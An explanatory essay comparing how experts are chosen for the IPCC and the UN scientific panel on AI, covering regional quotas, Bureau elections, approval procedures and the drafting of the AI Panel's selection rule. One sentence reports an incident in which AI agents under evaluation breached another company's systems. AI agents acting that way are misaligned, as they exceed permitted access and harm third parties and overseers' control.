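# Choosing the experts for IPCC assessments and for the UN scientific panel on AI

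## The two bodies and what their experts do

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the UN AI Panel) are United Nations bodies in which experts assess published research for governments. The IPCC has assessed research on climate change since 1988. The UN General Assembly created the UN AI Panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The experts on both bodies report what researchers have found and how certain those findings are, and leave policy decisions to governments.

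Both bodies need experts who know a technical literature well, but such people are not spread evenly over the world, and the governments that receive the reports want to see their own regions among the experts. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described these two demands in a June 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He argues that governments grant legitimacy to institutions they see as responsive to their priorities and representative of different national contexts, while scientific credibility depends on rigorous method and freedom from political influence. Too much government involvement damages that credibility, but without any, the findings may be of no use to policymakers. Oweke is writing about the institutions as a whole, but the list of experts is the first thing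 a government can judge, months or years before there is a report to read.

### The IPCC, from governments to chapter teams

The IPCC's members are 195 governments, not scientists. Their representatives meet at least once a year and decide by consensus, according to the IPCC's account of its structure. They settle the budget, agree on the outline of each report and elect the scientists who will lead the work. Each government also names a focal point, an office that keeps a list of national experts, sends in nominations and collects the government's comments on drafts. Britain's focal point is in the energy ministry, according to the UK government's *IPCC Seventh Assessment Report (AR7)* (2025). Experts can also be nominated by observer organisations, the non-profit and international bodies that the governments have admitted to their meetings.

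The elected scientists form the IPCC Bureau, which has 34 members who serve for one assessment cycle. Governments elected the current members in July 2023. Regional balance matters both when governments elect the Bureau and when the Bureau chooses authors. The IPCC groups Bureau members by the six regions of the World Meteorological Organization, one of its two parent bodies. When governments enlarged the Bureau from 31 members, they gave two of the new places to Africa and one to Asia.

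Three Working Groups divide the work below the Bureau. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II covers its impacts and how people and ecosystems can adapt, and Working Group III covers ways to limit it. Each group's co-chairs and vice-chairs form its Working Group Bureau, which builds the chapter teams.

Each Working Group has a technical support unit, a staff office that gives the group's leaders scientific and organisational help. According to an older IPCC page, *Structure*, the government of the developed-country co-chair hosts and pays for the unit. For the current cycle, the IPCC lists France as host for Working Group I, the Netherlands and Singapore for Working Group II, and the United States and Malaysia for Working Group III. However, when the Trump administration announced in January 2026 that it was leaving the IPCC, it had already stopped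 funding the organisation and had nominated no authors, according to E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*. In its response, the IPCC still counted 195 members.

Hughes (2024) counts these offices among the IPCC's five units, along with the panel, the bureau, the secretariat and the authors, and argues that administrative authority matters alongside scientific and political authority. That seems right for selection at least, since a few unpaid scientists could hardly sift thousands of CVs without staff.

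The chapter teams do the assessing. For the Seventh Assessment Report (AR7), the IPCC announced in August 2025 that it had appointed 664 experts from 111 countries, out of 3,771 nominees. These experts hold three kinds of post, and the IPCC (2013) lists the duties of each in its procedures for preparing reports.

- Coordinating lead authors run a chapter. They are lead authors with the added job of pulling the sections together, on time and to a common standard, and of handling questions that cut across chapters. There are usually two to a chapter, one from a developed and one from a developing country.
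- Lead authors are responsible for particular sections. Their main task is synthesis, and they need not write original text themselves. They have to weigh the literature, answer the reviewers' comments and record any scientifically valid view that does not fit the consensus.
- Review editors draft nothing. They help to find reviewers, check that the authors have given each substantive comment proper consideration, and advise on how to treat controversies. Each chapter has between two and four of them.

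In its announcement, the IPCC calls all 664 experts "authors", including the review editors. That figure excludes the contributing authors, hundreds of specialists whom the lead authors bring in later to supply a passage, a graph or some data. A contributing author may know more about a given point than anyone on the team, but the appointed lead authors control the text and can edit, merge or amend any contribution.

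That control has limits. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both they and governments comment on the second. Governments then accept the full chapters as a whole but go line by line through the Summary for Policymakers, the short version that most officials will read. A government with no expert on a chapter team still has two later chances to object.

The IPCC pays neither its authors nor its Bureau members. Its trust fund covers travel for eligible experts and delegates, but authors must put in many hours of work, either through their employers' goodwill or in their own time. An assessment cycle lasts five to seven years. When the IPCC appointed the AR7 authors, it expected the Working Group reports to start appearing in mid-2028 and the final synthesis by late 2029. The authors have now been working for a year, but governments have still not agreed on the dates. They disagree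 over whether all three Working Group reports should come out in time for the global stocktake, a UN review of progress on climate that ends in 2028. On 4 December 2026 they approved a budget for 2027 and put off the timetable to a meeting in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

### The UN AI Panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the AI Panel a narrower task and a much simpler structure than the IPCC's. Its members are to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, excluding military uses. They are to produce one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and may add thematic briefs on single questions.

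The 40 members serve in a personal capacity, not as delegates of a government or an employer. Their three-year term runs from February 2026 to February 2029. Like IPCC authors, they work without pay, a condition stated in the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. The General Assembly encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, including travel support for participants from developing countries.

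The UN panel has no elected bureau above its members and no larger body of authors below them. The 40 members choose two co-chairs from among themselves, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs. Members can form working groups and consult outside experts informally. The UN's digital technology office coordinates a secretariat that includes people from the UN agencies ITU (the International Telecommunication Union) and UNESCO. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, this secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the findings need no UN review or approval.

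The members present their annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days that the General Assembly set up in the same resolution. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups attend to compare practices and discuss cooperation. The Dialogue has no power to regulate. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Panel had published a preliminary report five days earlier, four months after its own first meeting. The United Nations (2026) described that report as groundwork for a first comprehensive one in 2027. In September, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) announced the Panel's first thematic brief. The brief is about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

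The choice of members matters more for the UN Panel than for the IPCC because governments have no line-by-line approval in which to reopen the Panel's findings. They can question the co-chairs at the General Assembly up to twice a year, but most of their influence over the text comes through the choice of who writes it. Oweke reports that governments fought over this influence when they negotiated the resolution. The developing countries' bloc wanted a larger government role in nominating experts and a channel for guidance on how the Panel runs itself, while the richer countries opposed any route for government influence.

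The AI panel is also small, with only 40 seats. Its preliminary report covers seven domains, from the science of AI to its effects on the economy, human rights and children. An even split would give each domain fewer than six people, who would also have to represent every region of the world. An IPCC Working Group Bureau can put a specialist on rainfall in one chapter and a specialist on city planning in another, and balance regions across the whole report. The AI panel has much less room to do this.

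### What expertise and representation mean

For both bodies, expertise is the ability to judge the research in some part of the subject, as a person's publications or other work show. Who counts as an expert depends on how broadly each body defines its subject. The IPCC asks for scientific, technical and socio-economic expertise, which lets in economists and political scientists as well as physicists. The UN's open call defined the subject of AI about as broadly. It listed AI research, applied work in fields such as medicine, agriculture and transport, and a third group that includes economics, ethics, law and public policy. Ressa, whose field is disinformation and press freedom, qualifies under the UN's definition, but would not if only people who build or study AI systems counted as experts.

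Representation means that the experts include people from the groups that the findings concern. In these two selections, the groups are mostly countries, sorted by region or level of development, and women and men. The experts have no mandate from these groups, so a Kenyan member of the AI Panel would not speak for Kenya. Representation also cannot mean a seat for every country. AR7 has 664 authors, but at least 84 of the IPCC's 195 member countries have none. Even if all 40 members of the AI Panel came from different countries, more than 150 of the UN's 193 member states would have no national on it.

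Standring and Lidskog, in *(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?* (2021), sort the arguments for diversity in the IPCC into instrumental, substantive and co-productive logics. Sorting them by the evidence that would support them is more useful for comparing two selections, and gives three reasons for representation: local knowledge, fairness and acceptance.

Experts from a region may know conditions there, and studies of it, that outsiders miss. The IPCC's procedures ask Working Group Bureaus to make every effort to put experts from a region on the chapters about it, while allowing outsiders who have something essential to contribute. Chapter authors who cite a source in another language must supply a summary in English, but someone on the team must first know that the source exists. Örebro University's *What does diversity mean for IPCC?*, a summary of Standring and Lidskog's article,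 adds that the need for experts from different places will grow as climate policy gives more recognition to social and cultural factors, because people in different places understand the problem and its solutions differently. By this argument, representation is a form of expertise, and a more mixed team should cite different studies or raise different questions. Citizenship is only a rough guide to that expertise, though, since a foreign hydrologist who has worked in the Sahel for thirty years may know the region better than a citizen who left at eighteen.

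Fairness between groups concerns how candidates are treated. A seat brings recognition and a say in which findings reach governments, so if equally qualified people from one group get fewer seats, they have a complaint even if the report would have been the same. The natural evidence is the selection rate, the share of a group's nominees or applicants who are chosen. It can mislead because it leaves out people who were never nominated or never applied.

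Whether a report's findings are accepted depends on its readers. When governments were setting up the IPCC, several developing countries feared that Western dominance of climate science would let the West dictate terms, according to an IPCC history from INGSA (2023), a network for science advice to governments. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appealed to a similar concern in his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, saying that the AI Panel would let all states take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. Of the three reasons, acceptance is the hardest to test, since governments accept or reject findings on many grounds besides who wrote them. It is also the hardest to reconcile with expertise. A government may trust an official it nominated over a better scientist of the same nationality whom it did not nominate,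 and a selector who cared only about acceptance would pick the official.

Governments in the IPCC nominate most of the candidates. Scientists elected by those governments then choose the authors, and the governments do not vote on individual authors afterward. For the UN's AI Panel, anyone qualified could apply, and governments formally made the final decision.

| | IPCC (AR7) | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|
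| Size | 664 authors | 40 members |
| Length of cycle | Five to seven years | One report a year; members serve for three years |
| Who nominates | Governments, observer organisations and Bureau members | Candidates apply in an open call; governments may also nominate |
| Who selects | The Working Group Bureaus | The UN Secretary-General, who recommends a list of 40 |
| Who confirms | No separate vote; the Working Group Bureaus report to member governments | The UN General Assembly, which appoints the members |

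## Deciding which seats are for expertise and which for representation

A body that needs both expertise and representation can look for both in the same people or assign them to separate layers. Its founders have to choose before anyone writes criteria or gathers names, because the choice determines what each seat is for.

The three reasons for representation apply to different layers. Local knowledge helps only where people read the studies and draft the text, so the authors need it. Acceptance depends on governments, and founders can give them a separate role, such as commenting on drafts or approving a summary, without taking seats from authors. Fairness matters wherever a seat brings recognition or power, as nearly every seat does. A separate layer for governments can therefore reduce the need for representation among the authors, but not eliminate it.

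### Regional seats in the IPCC Bureau

The IPCC has three layers. Government delegates sit in the plenary, where they speak for their countries and need no scientific training. Authors write the chapters without representing any country. The Bureau sits between these two layers and must combine representation and expertise. Only governments can nominate or elect its members, but each nominee must have the qualifications the plenary has set for the post.

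In its election rules, the IPCC (2022) divides 33 of the 34 Bureau seats among six regions. The remaining seat belongs to the Chair, who does not represent a region. When governments last voted, in July 2023, they filled every regional quota exactly.

| Region | IPCC members | Bureau seats | Home countries of those elected in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 7 | Algeria, Congo, Gambia, Ghana, Kenya, Senegal, Tanzania |
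| Asia | 32 | 6 | China, India, Japan, Nepal, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia |
| South America | 12 | 4 | Argentina, Chile, Peru, Venezuela |
| North and Central America, Caribbean | 23 | 4 | Bahamas, Canada, Cuba, United States |
| South-West Pacific | 22 | 4 | Australia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore |
| Europe | 52 | 8 | France, Germany, Hungary, Latvia, Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland, Türkiye |

The seats are not proportional to each region's number of countries or its population. South America has one seat for every three member countries and Africa has one for almost every eight, while Asia, with about half the world's population, has fewer seats than Europe. The current Chair, Jim Skea of the United Kingdom, brings Europe's total to nine of the 34 seats.

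Within the Bureau, every region must also have someone in each of the three Working Group Bureaus and in the Executive Committee. One co-chair of each Working Group must come from a developing country, and at least one must come from a country ready to host the technical support unit. Governments need only consider promoting gender balance.

Governments fill the posts in order of rank, from the Chair down to the vice-chairs of the Working Groups. Each delegation has one vote and casts it in secret. A candidate needs more than half of the valid votes to win, and there is a run-off if nobody gets them. Once a region has all its seats, its remaining candidates drop off the ballot, however good they are, so each result can change who can stand in the next round.

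Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 25–28 July 2023* (2023), by a reporting service that attends IPCC sessions, shows how this worked in practice. Debra Roberts of South Africa, who had co-chaired Working Group II in the previous cycle, lost the race for Chair and then lost a vice-chair's post to Ladislaus Chang'a of Tanzania. Governments held another vote among the runners-up for the last vice-chair's post, but Roberts could not stand because the three vice-chairs must come from different regions and Chang'a had already been elected from Africa. Ramón Pichs-Madruga of Cuba, who had finished one vote behind her in the earlier round, won the post. He was a former co-chair of Working Group III, so the regional rule narrowed the choice without any obvious loss of experience.

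Regional seats can also leave out the countries in a region with the most at stake. Fourteen of the 22 members in the South-West Pacific are Pacific island states, but none of them got any of the region's four seats. Morgan Wairiu of Solomon Islands stood for Working Group II but received only 14 of 130 valid votes.

The softer rule on gender had less effect than the regional quotas. Women held four of the 12 top posts in the previous cycle and won three in 2023. The difference is one person, and women made up only 38% of the candidates governments had nominated in advance, so the vote may not explain the drop. Still, governments faced no penalty for nominating only men, whereas a region that had filled its quota could win no more seats.

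The quotas were meant to guarantee every region a place, but they also took a great deal of time. Governments had expected about 30 rounds of voting and held more than 45, many of them lasting an hour or more. Europe and South America both wanted extra seats in Working Group II, which would have enlarged that group and left gaps in Working Group III. The United States objected that a region without a suitable candidate for a group could leave its place vacant, and Argentina found a voting order that everyone could accept. By then delegates were leaving to catch flights. The number of valid votes fell from 157 in the first round for Chair to 118 for the last Bureau seat, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin notes that many developing countries could not stay to the end. Some governments therefore had no vote on who would fill the later seats.

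### Line-by-line approval

The plenary also has great power over the text. After two rounds of comments on the drafts, governments alone review each Working Group report once more. Delegates then go through the Summary for Policymakers sentence by sentence to find wording that every government present can accept. The authors attend to check that each change agrees with their chapters. Governments later review the synthesis report's summary the same way.

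The argument for this procedure is that a government that has agreed to each sentence of the summary can hardly dismiss it as someone else's opinion in climate negotiations. Oweke's Council on Foreign Relations article describes the layers as a way to give governments their own space while experts remain responsible for assessing the evidence.

The drawback is that governments can remove material from the summary. In 2014, delegates approving the Working Group III summary in Berlin removed graphs that sorted countries' emissions by income level. The graphs stayed in the underlying report, where far fewer officials would see them. The authors' presence protects well against false statements but less well against omissions, since a summary can leave out an awkward finding and still be accurate.

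Approval sessions also run late, which hurts smaller delegations most, as in the 2023 election. Delegates from many developing countries had already left when governments finished approving the last synthesis report in March 2023. A government that can send one person for four days benefits less from its seat in the plenary than one that can send ten people for as long as the session lasts.

Because the plenary decides by consensus, a few governments can also delay work long before there is any text to approve. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable for AR7. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among those pressing hardest for the reports on impacts and mitigation to come out after the global stocktake. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), written for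 the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that governments in Addis Ababa narrowed the choice to four schedules. The last Working Group report would appear in September 2028 under the fastest and in July 2029 under the slowest, a difference of ten months. When governments postponed the decision again on 4 December, Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, told *Le Figaro* that work could go on, but "under very difficult conditions", as Carbon Brief noted.

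Both camps say they are defending inclusion. At the October 2025 session in Lima, Kenya called a realistic timeline "a great equalizer", because tight deadlines are hardest on authors and officials in poorer countries. Vanuatu replied that delay would deprive countries of crucial science before important international meetings, and several other small island states agreed. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27–30 October 2025* (2025) records these exchanges and notes that only 89 of the 195 members attended. By comparison, 170 members attended for the 2023 election.

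The governments in the plenary represent states directly, which no author can do, but they do not produce a single developing-country view. Their presence also does not reduce the need for local knowledge, so the IPCC still has to balance its chapter teams by region. It therefore has to provide for representation in all three layers.

### One tier of 40 in the UN AI Panel

The UN General Assembly asked the same 40 people to provide both expertise and representation. It listed outstanding expertise and geographical and gender balance together, and it required candidates to commit to meeting, drafting and reviewing. The members therefore do the work of both IPCC authors and the IPCC Bureau. If they fill all the offices open to them, two co-chairs and three vice-chairs, five of the 40 will run the Panel as well as write for it.

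The UN panel's clearest rule on representation is that one co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel's members elect the co-chairs themselves, whereas governments elect the IPCC's. In March 2026 the members elected Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Ressa, who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize for her defence of press freedom. The two also differ in expertise, although the rule would have allowed two computer scientists.

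Labels such as "developing country" are a crude measure of whom a person represents. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* describes Ressa as a dual citizen of the Philippines and the United States. The General Assembly did not define "developed" and "developing" countries, or say how to count people who are citizens of both. The IPCC has the same difficulty. In 2023, governments gave the developing-country post at the head of Working Group II to Winston Chow of Singapore, one of the richest countries in the world per person. Neither case casts doubt on the person's fitness for the job. But a selector can fill the developing-country seat without finding anyone who knows what AI or climate change is like in a poor country.

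The General Assembly holds its dialogue with the co-chairs only "to hear views". A government that dislikes a finding can object there but cannot delete it. Bengio and Ressa attended one such briefing when Annalena Baerbock was the Assembly's president, according to a United Nations transcript.

The argument for this design is partly about speed. The Panel published 59 pages four months after its first meeting. Under all four schedules the IPCC is considering, its first Working Group report will appear in April or May 2028, more than two and a half years after its authors were appointed. Part of the difference arises because an IPCC report is far longer and goes through three rounds of review. Oweke writes that the IPCC's long cycles allow an extensive review of drafts, and that the Panel's thematic briefs receive less scrutiny than its annual reports. But an assessment of AI that took six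 years would describe systems that nobody used any more, so the Panel could not copy the IPCC's timetable.

The other part of the argument is that the AI panel is independent. It has no approval session, so no government can demand softer wording in exchange for its consent. Its members can also start a report without the agreement of 193 governments, which avoids the kind of deadlock that has delayed AR7.

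Choosing one expert from each of the UN's five regions for each of the seven domains in the preliminary report would fill 35 of the panel's 40 seats, before accounting for gender or the different branches of a domain. In practice, a member can cover more than one domain, and some regions have few specialists in some domains. Even so, the Secretary-General could rarely choose a member for expertise, region or gender alone.

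Losing a member is also more serious on a body as small as the AI Panel. If a vice-chair of an IPCC Working Group resigns, the IPCC asks that person's region to nominate a replacement with the right expertise. The General Assembly's resolution on the AI Panel has no such rule. A single resignation could deprive the Panel of both its only specialist in a field and one of its few members from a region.

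The Panel also has no plenary to set its rules. Oweke points out that in the IPCC, governments decide the rules on conflicts of interest, report preparation and decision-making. Governments could not agree on such rules for the AI Panel, so they passed a vague resolution that did not define how the rules would be made. This protects the members from interference in their procedures, but it also gives them more work, and nobody outside the Panel has approved the rules they follow.

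### A country panel beside the writers

The International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment that Bengio also chairs, has a third arrangement. It grew out of the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report covers general-purpose AI systems and their risks, a narrower subject than the UN Panel's. The UK's AI Security Institute provides its secretariat.

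Bengio and a team of writers draft the report. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the European Union, the OECD and the UN, nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel. The panel comments on the drafts, but Bengio and the writers have full discretion over the content. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition as writers, advisers or reviewers.

This design provides representation with very little loss of expertise. A country can have its nominee on the advisory panel without displacing a writer, and the chair can recruit writers for what they know about cyberattacks or model evaluation without asking whether their region already has enough places. Governments learn early what the report will say and can point out errors, but they have no veto. The design also avoids much of the IPCC's delay, because the writers have to consider comments but not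 negotiate over them.

However, an adviser from Kenya may know of research that the writers have missed, but the writers decide whether to include it. Advisory seats are the weakest place to put representation if the aim is to bring in local knowledge, because the people who have it comment on a text that others have already framed. The arrangement is also unfair if most of the writers come from a few rich countries while the rest of the world fills the advisory seats. And since most of the UN's 193 member states have no nominee, it is hard to claim that the report has the worldwide acceptance that the General Assembly wanted for its own panel.

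The UN Panel can borrow part of this arrangement without a new resolution, because its members may set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. This would reverse the Safety Report's structure, with a representative core and additional specialists outside it. Some of this may already be happening, since Mila, the AI institute in Quebec that Bengio founded, says that several members of its community contributed to the preliminary report. Outside help reduces how much expertise the 40 members must supply themselves, but members at large institutes can find it more easily than those at small universities.

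## Writing the selection rule

Once a panel's founders have decided what its seats are for, they have to tell the selectors what to look for. IPCC member governments did this with a short list of aims for author teams, in Appendix A to the principles that govern the panel's work. For the UN AI Panel, governments put the rule in one long sentence, paragraph 3 of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). That sentence includes both aims and limits that the Secretary-General may not exceed.

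| | IPCC authors (Appendix A) | UN AI Panel (paragraph 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the rule covers | Coordinating lead authors and lead authors of "a chapter, a report or its summary" | All 40 members |
| Expertise | A range of scientific, technical and socio-economic expertise | "Outstanding expertise" in AI and related fields, and an interdisciplinary perspective |
| Range of views | An aim | Not mentioned |
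| Geography | An aim, with a minimum for developing countries | An aim, taking into account candidates from countries at different levels of technology |
| Gender balance | An aim | An aim |
| Mix of new and experienced people | An aim | Not mentioned |
| Nationality | No limit | No more than two members of the same nationality |
| Employer | No limit | No more than two members with the same affiliation, and no UN employees |
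| Governments' nominations | One source of names among several | "Due consideration" |
| Explaining the choice | The Working Group Bureau reports how far it achieved the aims | No such duty |

The IPCC aims for a range of views among its authors, but the UN panel's rule includes no such aim. Authors have a lot of influence over which positions a chapter discusses, and they tend to give their own too much weight, so a team that agrees on everything may leave out a serious objection. Experts on AI disagree sharply about how dangerous the technology is, yet the Secretary-General could satisfy every clause of paragraph 3 with 40 people who all take the same side.

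The UN rule also has no provision for newcomers, which made sense for a panel with no former members. The question will come up when all 40 terms end in February 2029. An early draft allowed members a second term and staggered some appointments, but the final text has neither provision.

### What the IPCC's minimum applies to

Under Appendix A, the make-up of an author group "shall aim to reflect" a range of views and expertise, geographical representation, a mixture of people with and without IPCC experience, and gender balance. The word "shall" normally marks a duty, which here is only to aim for this mix. Only the item on geography includes numbers: "there should be at least one and normally two or more from developing countries".

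The IPCC applies the whole list to the coordinating lead authors and lead authors "for a chapter, a report or its summary". The sensible reading is that each of these groups must meet the minimum separately, including every chapter team. If the minimum applied only to a report as a whole, one person among a hundred or more would satisfy it. The version of Appendix A that governments amended in 2008 was clearer because it set the same minimum for "a section or chapter of a Report". The newer text, however, also covers the people who draft the summary.

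The minimum of one is low even for a single chapter. When Working Group II chose its teams for the Fifth Assessment Report in 2010, it looked for two coordinating lead authors and six lead authors per chapter. According to the IPCC, one of the two coordinating lead authors usually came from a developing country or an economy in transition. That practice alone would have met the minimum in most chapters.

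Current teams are far above the minimum. Working Group I has ten chapters in AR7, so two people per chapter would make 20. The IPCC's *Report by Working Group I* (2025) counts 88 experts from developing countries and economies in transition among the 193 selected. The minimum therefore matters mostly for single chapters on narrow specialities, where a team could come entirely from rich countries even if the average for the whole report is good.

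However, those totals cannot show whether the safeguard works. The minimum counts only authors from developing countries, but the IPCC adds them together with those from economies in transition. The 193 also include review editors, whom the minimum does not cover. When the Working Group I Bureau restated the aims for AR7, it applied them to review editors as well. This extends the concern for balance to more people, but taken literally it would also let a Bureau meet a chapter's minimum with a review editor, who does not draft the chapter. Checking whether the minimum has been met requires going through the author list chapter by chapter.

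### The 2010 review and what the IPCC changed

The current list resulted from an outside review. The Fourth Assessment Report of 2007 wrongly stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. After the error became public, the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine how the IPCC worked. Its committee, which had four months, heard from more than 400 people and reported at the end of August 2010.

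Most people who wrote to the committee about author selection approved of the teams. But few knew why the Working Groups had chosen some people over others, and many thought the criteria arbitrary. Some co-chairs had drawn up their own lists of criteria for the Fourth Assessment Report, which included factors such as age and ability to work in a team. Some scientists from developing countries complained that their focal points did not always nominate the best people. The committee warned that such an opaque process could raise suspicions of bias, and it recommended a formal set of criteria and processes.

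The committee also wrote that the IPCC had no formal criteria for choosing authors, which was a little too harsh. Under Appendix A, the Working Group Bureaus were already supposed to aim for a range of views, expertise and regions, and the appendix included the minimum for developing countries. But it did not mention gender or newcomers, and no Bureau had to explain afterwards how it had applied the rule.

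A second complaint was that geography counted for too much in some chapters. Almost everyone who wrote a regional chapter for Working Group II came from the region concerned. Five of the seven regional chapters had at most one outsider even among their contributing authors. Some scientists in the group said it was overlooking leading experts on a region who lived elsewhere. The committee supported special efforts to find local experts but insisted that having the best people judge the evidence should be a central principle. The IPCC's present rule on regional chapters follows the committee's recommendation almost word for word.

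Governments worked through the recommendations at sessions in Busan in October 2010, Abu Dhabi in May 2011 and Kampala in November 2011. The decisions from the first two sessions covered the selection of coordinating lead authors and lead authors, according to a summary by the IISD (2011), the research institute that publishes Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The review took up most of the Abu Dhabi session (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 10–13 May 2011*, 2011), and governments divided the work among four task groups.

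In Kampala, the IPCC (2011) extended the four aims to its workshops and expert meetings, but participants there need to reflect geographical representation only "as appropriate". Governments set a minimum number of experts from developing countries only for author teams. For scoping meetings, where experts draft the outline of a report, the IPCC adds people from stakeholder and user groups, including governments.

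The most useful change was probably that each Working Group Bureau must now report to governments on how it chose its authors and how far it achieved the aims, which gives governments something specific to question. The committee had asked for formal processes as well as criteria, but each Bureau still designs its own process. Governments also did not rank the four aims, so Appendix A contains no guidance on whether to appoint the best available sea ice specialist if choosing him would leave a chapter with no women and no newcomers.

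The new list came too late for at least one group, Working Group II, to use in the next assessment. That group had presented its chosen authors in May 2010, three months before the committee reported, so AR6 was its first full assessment in which the Bureau chose authors under the new aims.

### How governments negotiated the UN rule

The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the UN AI Panel. They first collected governments' ideas in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), dated 28 February. It proposed choosing experts for scientific merit and impartiality, with geographical balance and "gender, cultural, and linguistic diversity". Names would come from an open nomination process overseen by a selection committee. Cultural and linguistic diversity were missing from the selection criteria in the next draft and every later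 version. That was a loss for local knowledge, since the languages members speak affect which research they can read.

The ambassadors issued the zero draft, the first full text, on 19 March. It divided the Panel into two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20, and the General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40, with eight seats for each of the UN's five regional groups. The experts would run the working groups and oversee all the reports, and the advisers would contribute to them, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) by CADE, a civil society project that followed the talks. The Secretary-General would have had to consider geography and gender when choosing the experts, but he would not have had to meet any quota.

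Outside groups disagreed about who should sit on the Expert Committee. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) welcomed the committee's small size but wanted company scientists to be eligible, because much AI expertise is in the private sector. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, recommended a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government. Under this proposal, the Secretary-General would compile a list from open nominations, and a council of 40 member states would have to approve it.

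Governments discussed the zero draft five times between 1 April and 12 May, according to the timeline in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025). The first revision (Rev 1), issued on 15 May, merged the two committees into a single panel of 40, which ruled out regional shares for a separate group of advisers. The main question became who would choose the panel's members.

Rev 1 gave that job to a 20-person Independent Appointment Committee, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). Member states would nominate ten members, and the Plenary on AI, a new body of the General Assembly, would elect them. The Secretary-General would appoint the other ten. Of all the drafts, this one came closest to the IPCC's method, in which governments elect the people who choose the experts, although governments would have controlled only half of the committee's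 seats.

The arrangement lasted less than three weeks. In Rev 2, issued on 4 June, the ambassadors removed both the Appointment Committee and the Plenary, as CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) notes. The Secretary-General would hold an open call and recommend a list of 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint. The later drafts kept this method, and negotiators argued instead about the conditions attached to it.

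| Draft (2025) | Who chooses | Limits on who may sit | Nominations with special weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; General Assembly elects 40 advisers | Equal regional shares among the advisers | None specified |
| Rev 1, 15 May | Committee of 20, half of it elected from states' nominees | None in CADE's summary | None in CADE's summary |
| Rev 2, 4 June | Secretary-General recommends 40; General Assembly appoints them | None | From states and from others |
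| Rev 3, 24 June | As in Rev 2 | Two per nationality; no UN employees | From states and from others |
| Rev 4, 17 July | As in Rev 2 | Two per affiliation; no UN employees | None |
| Final text, 26 August | As in Rev 2 | Two per nationality and two per affiliation; no UN employees | From states only |

The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* gave the Secretary-General wide discretion. He had to look for outstanding expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective and a balance of regions and genders, and to give "due consideration" to nominations from states and others. It set no limit on how many people he could choose from one country.

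Rev 3 of the *Terms of Reference and Modalities* allowed no more than two members of any nationality. The ambassadors also added "balanced geographic representation" to the opening paragraph, which defines the Panel, and barred UN employees. Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations gives a likely reason for the bar, which is that governments wanted to protect the Panel from UN agencies that work on AI. He writes that these agencies compete for shrinking donations and lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates.

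In Rev 4, the ambassadors replaced the nationality cap with a cap on affiliation, as CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reports. This version of the *Terms of Reference and Modalities* would have allowed a dozen Americans from a dozen universities on the Panel, but not three employees of one company, whatever their nationalities. The ambassadors also deleted the clause on nominations, which removed the rule's mention of governments. In place of the clause, they asked the Secretary-General to take into account candidates from countries at "varying levels of technological development", including developing countries.

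Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) called Rev 4 the "final draft" in *Letter from the Co-Facilitators*. They sent it out on 17 July under the silence procedure, in which a text stands unless a government objects by the deadline, in this case one o'clock the next afternoon. The draft did not stand, and a fifth revision followed on 1 August. The text that the General Assembly adopted by consensus on 26 August restored the nationality cap alongside the cap on affiliation. It also restored "due consideration" for nominations, but only those from member states. A university or a charity could still encourage someone to apply, but the Secretary-General had no duty to give its support any weight. In the IPCC, by contrast, nominees of observer organisations go on the same lists as those of governments.

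The final wording looks like a compromise in the dispute Oweke describes, between developing countries that wanted more say over nominations and richer ones that wanted governments kept out. Under "due consideration", governments can nominate people and expect the Secretary-General to consider them, but he can reject them all. Candidates can also apply without their government's support. Oweke does not say which countries asked for which clause, so one can only infer that richer countries had the nominations removed and developing countries had them restored.

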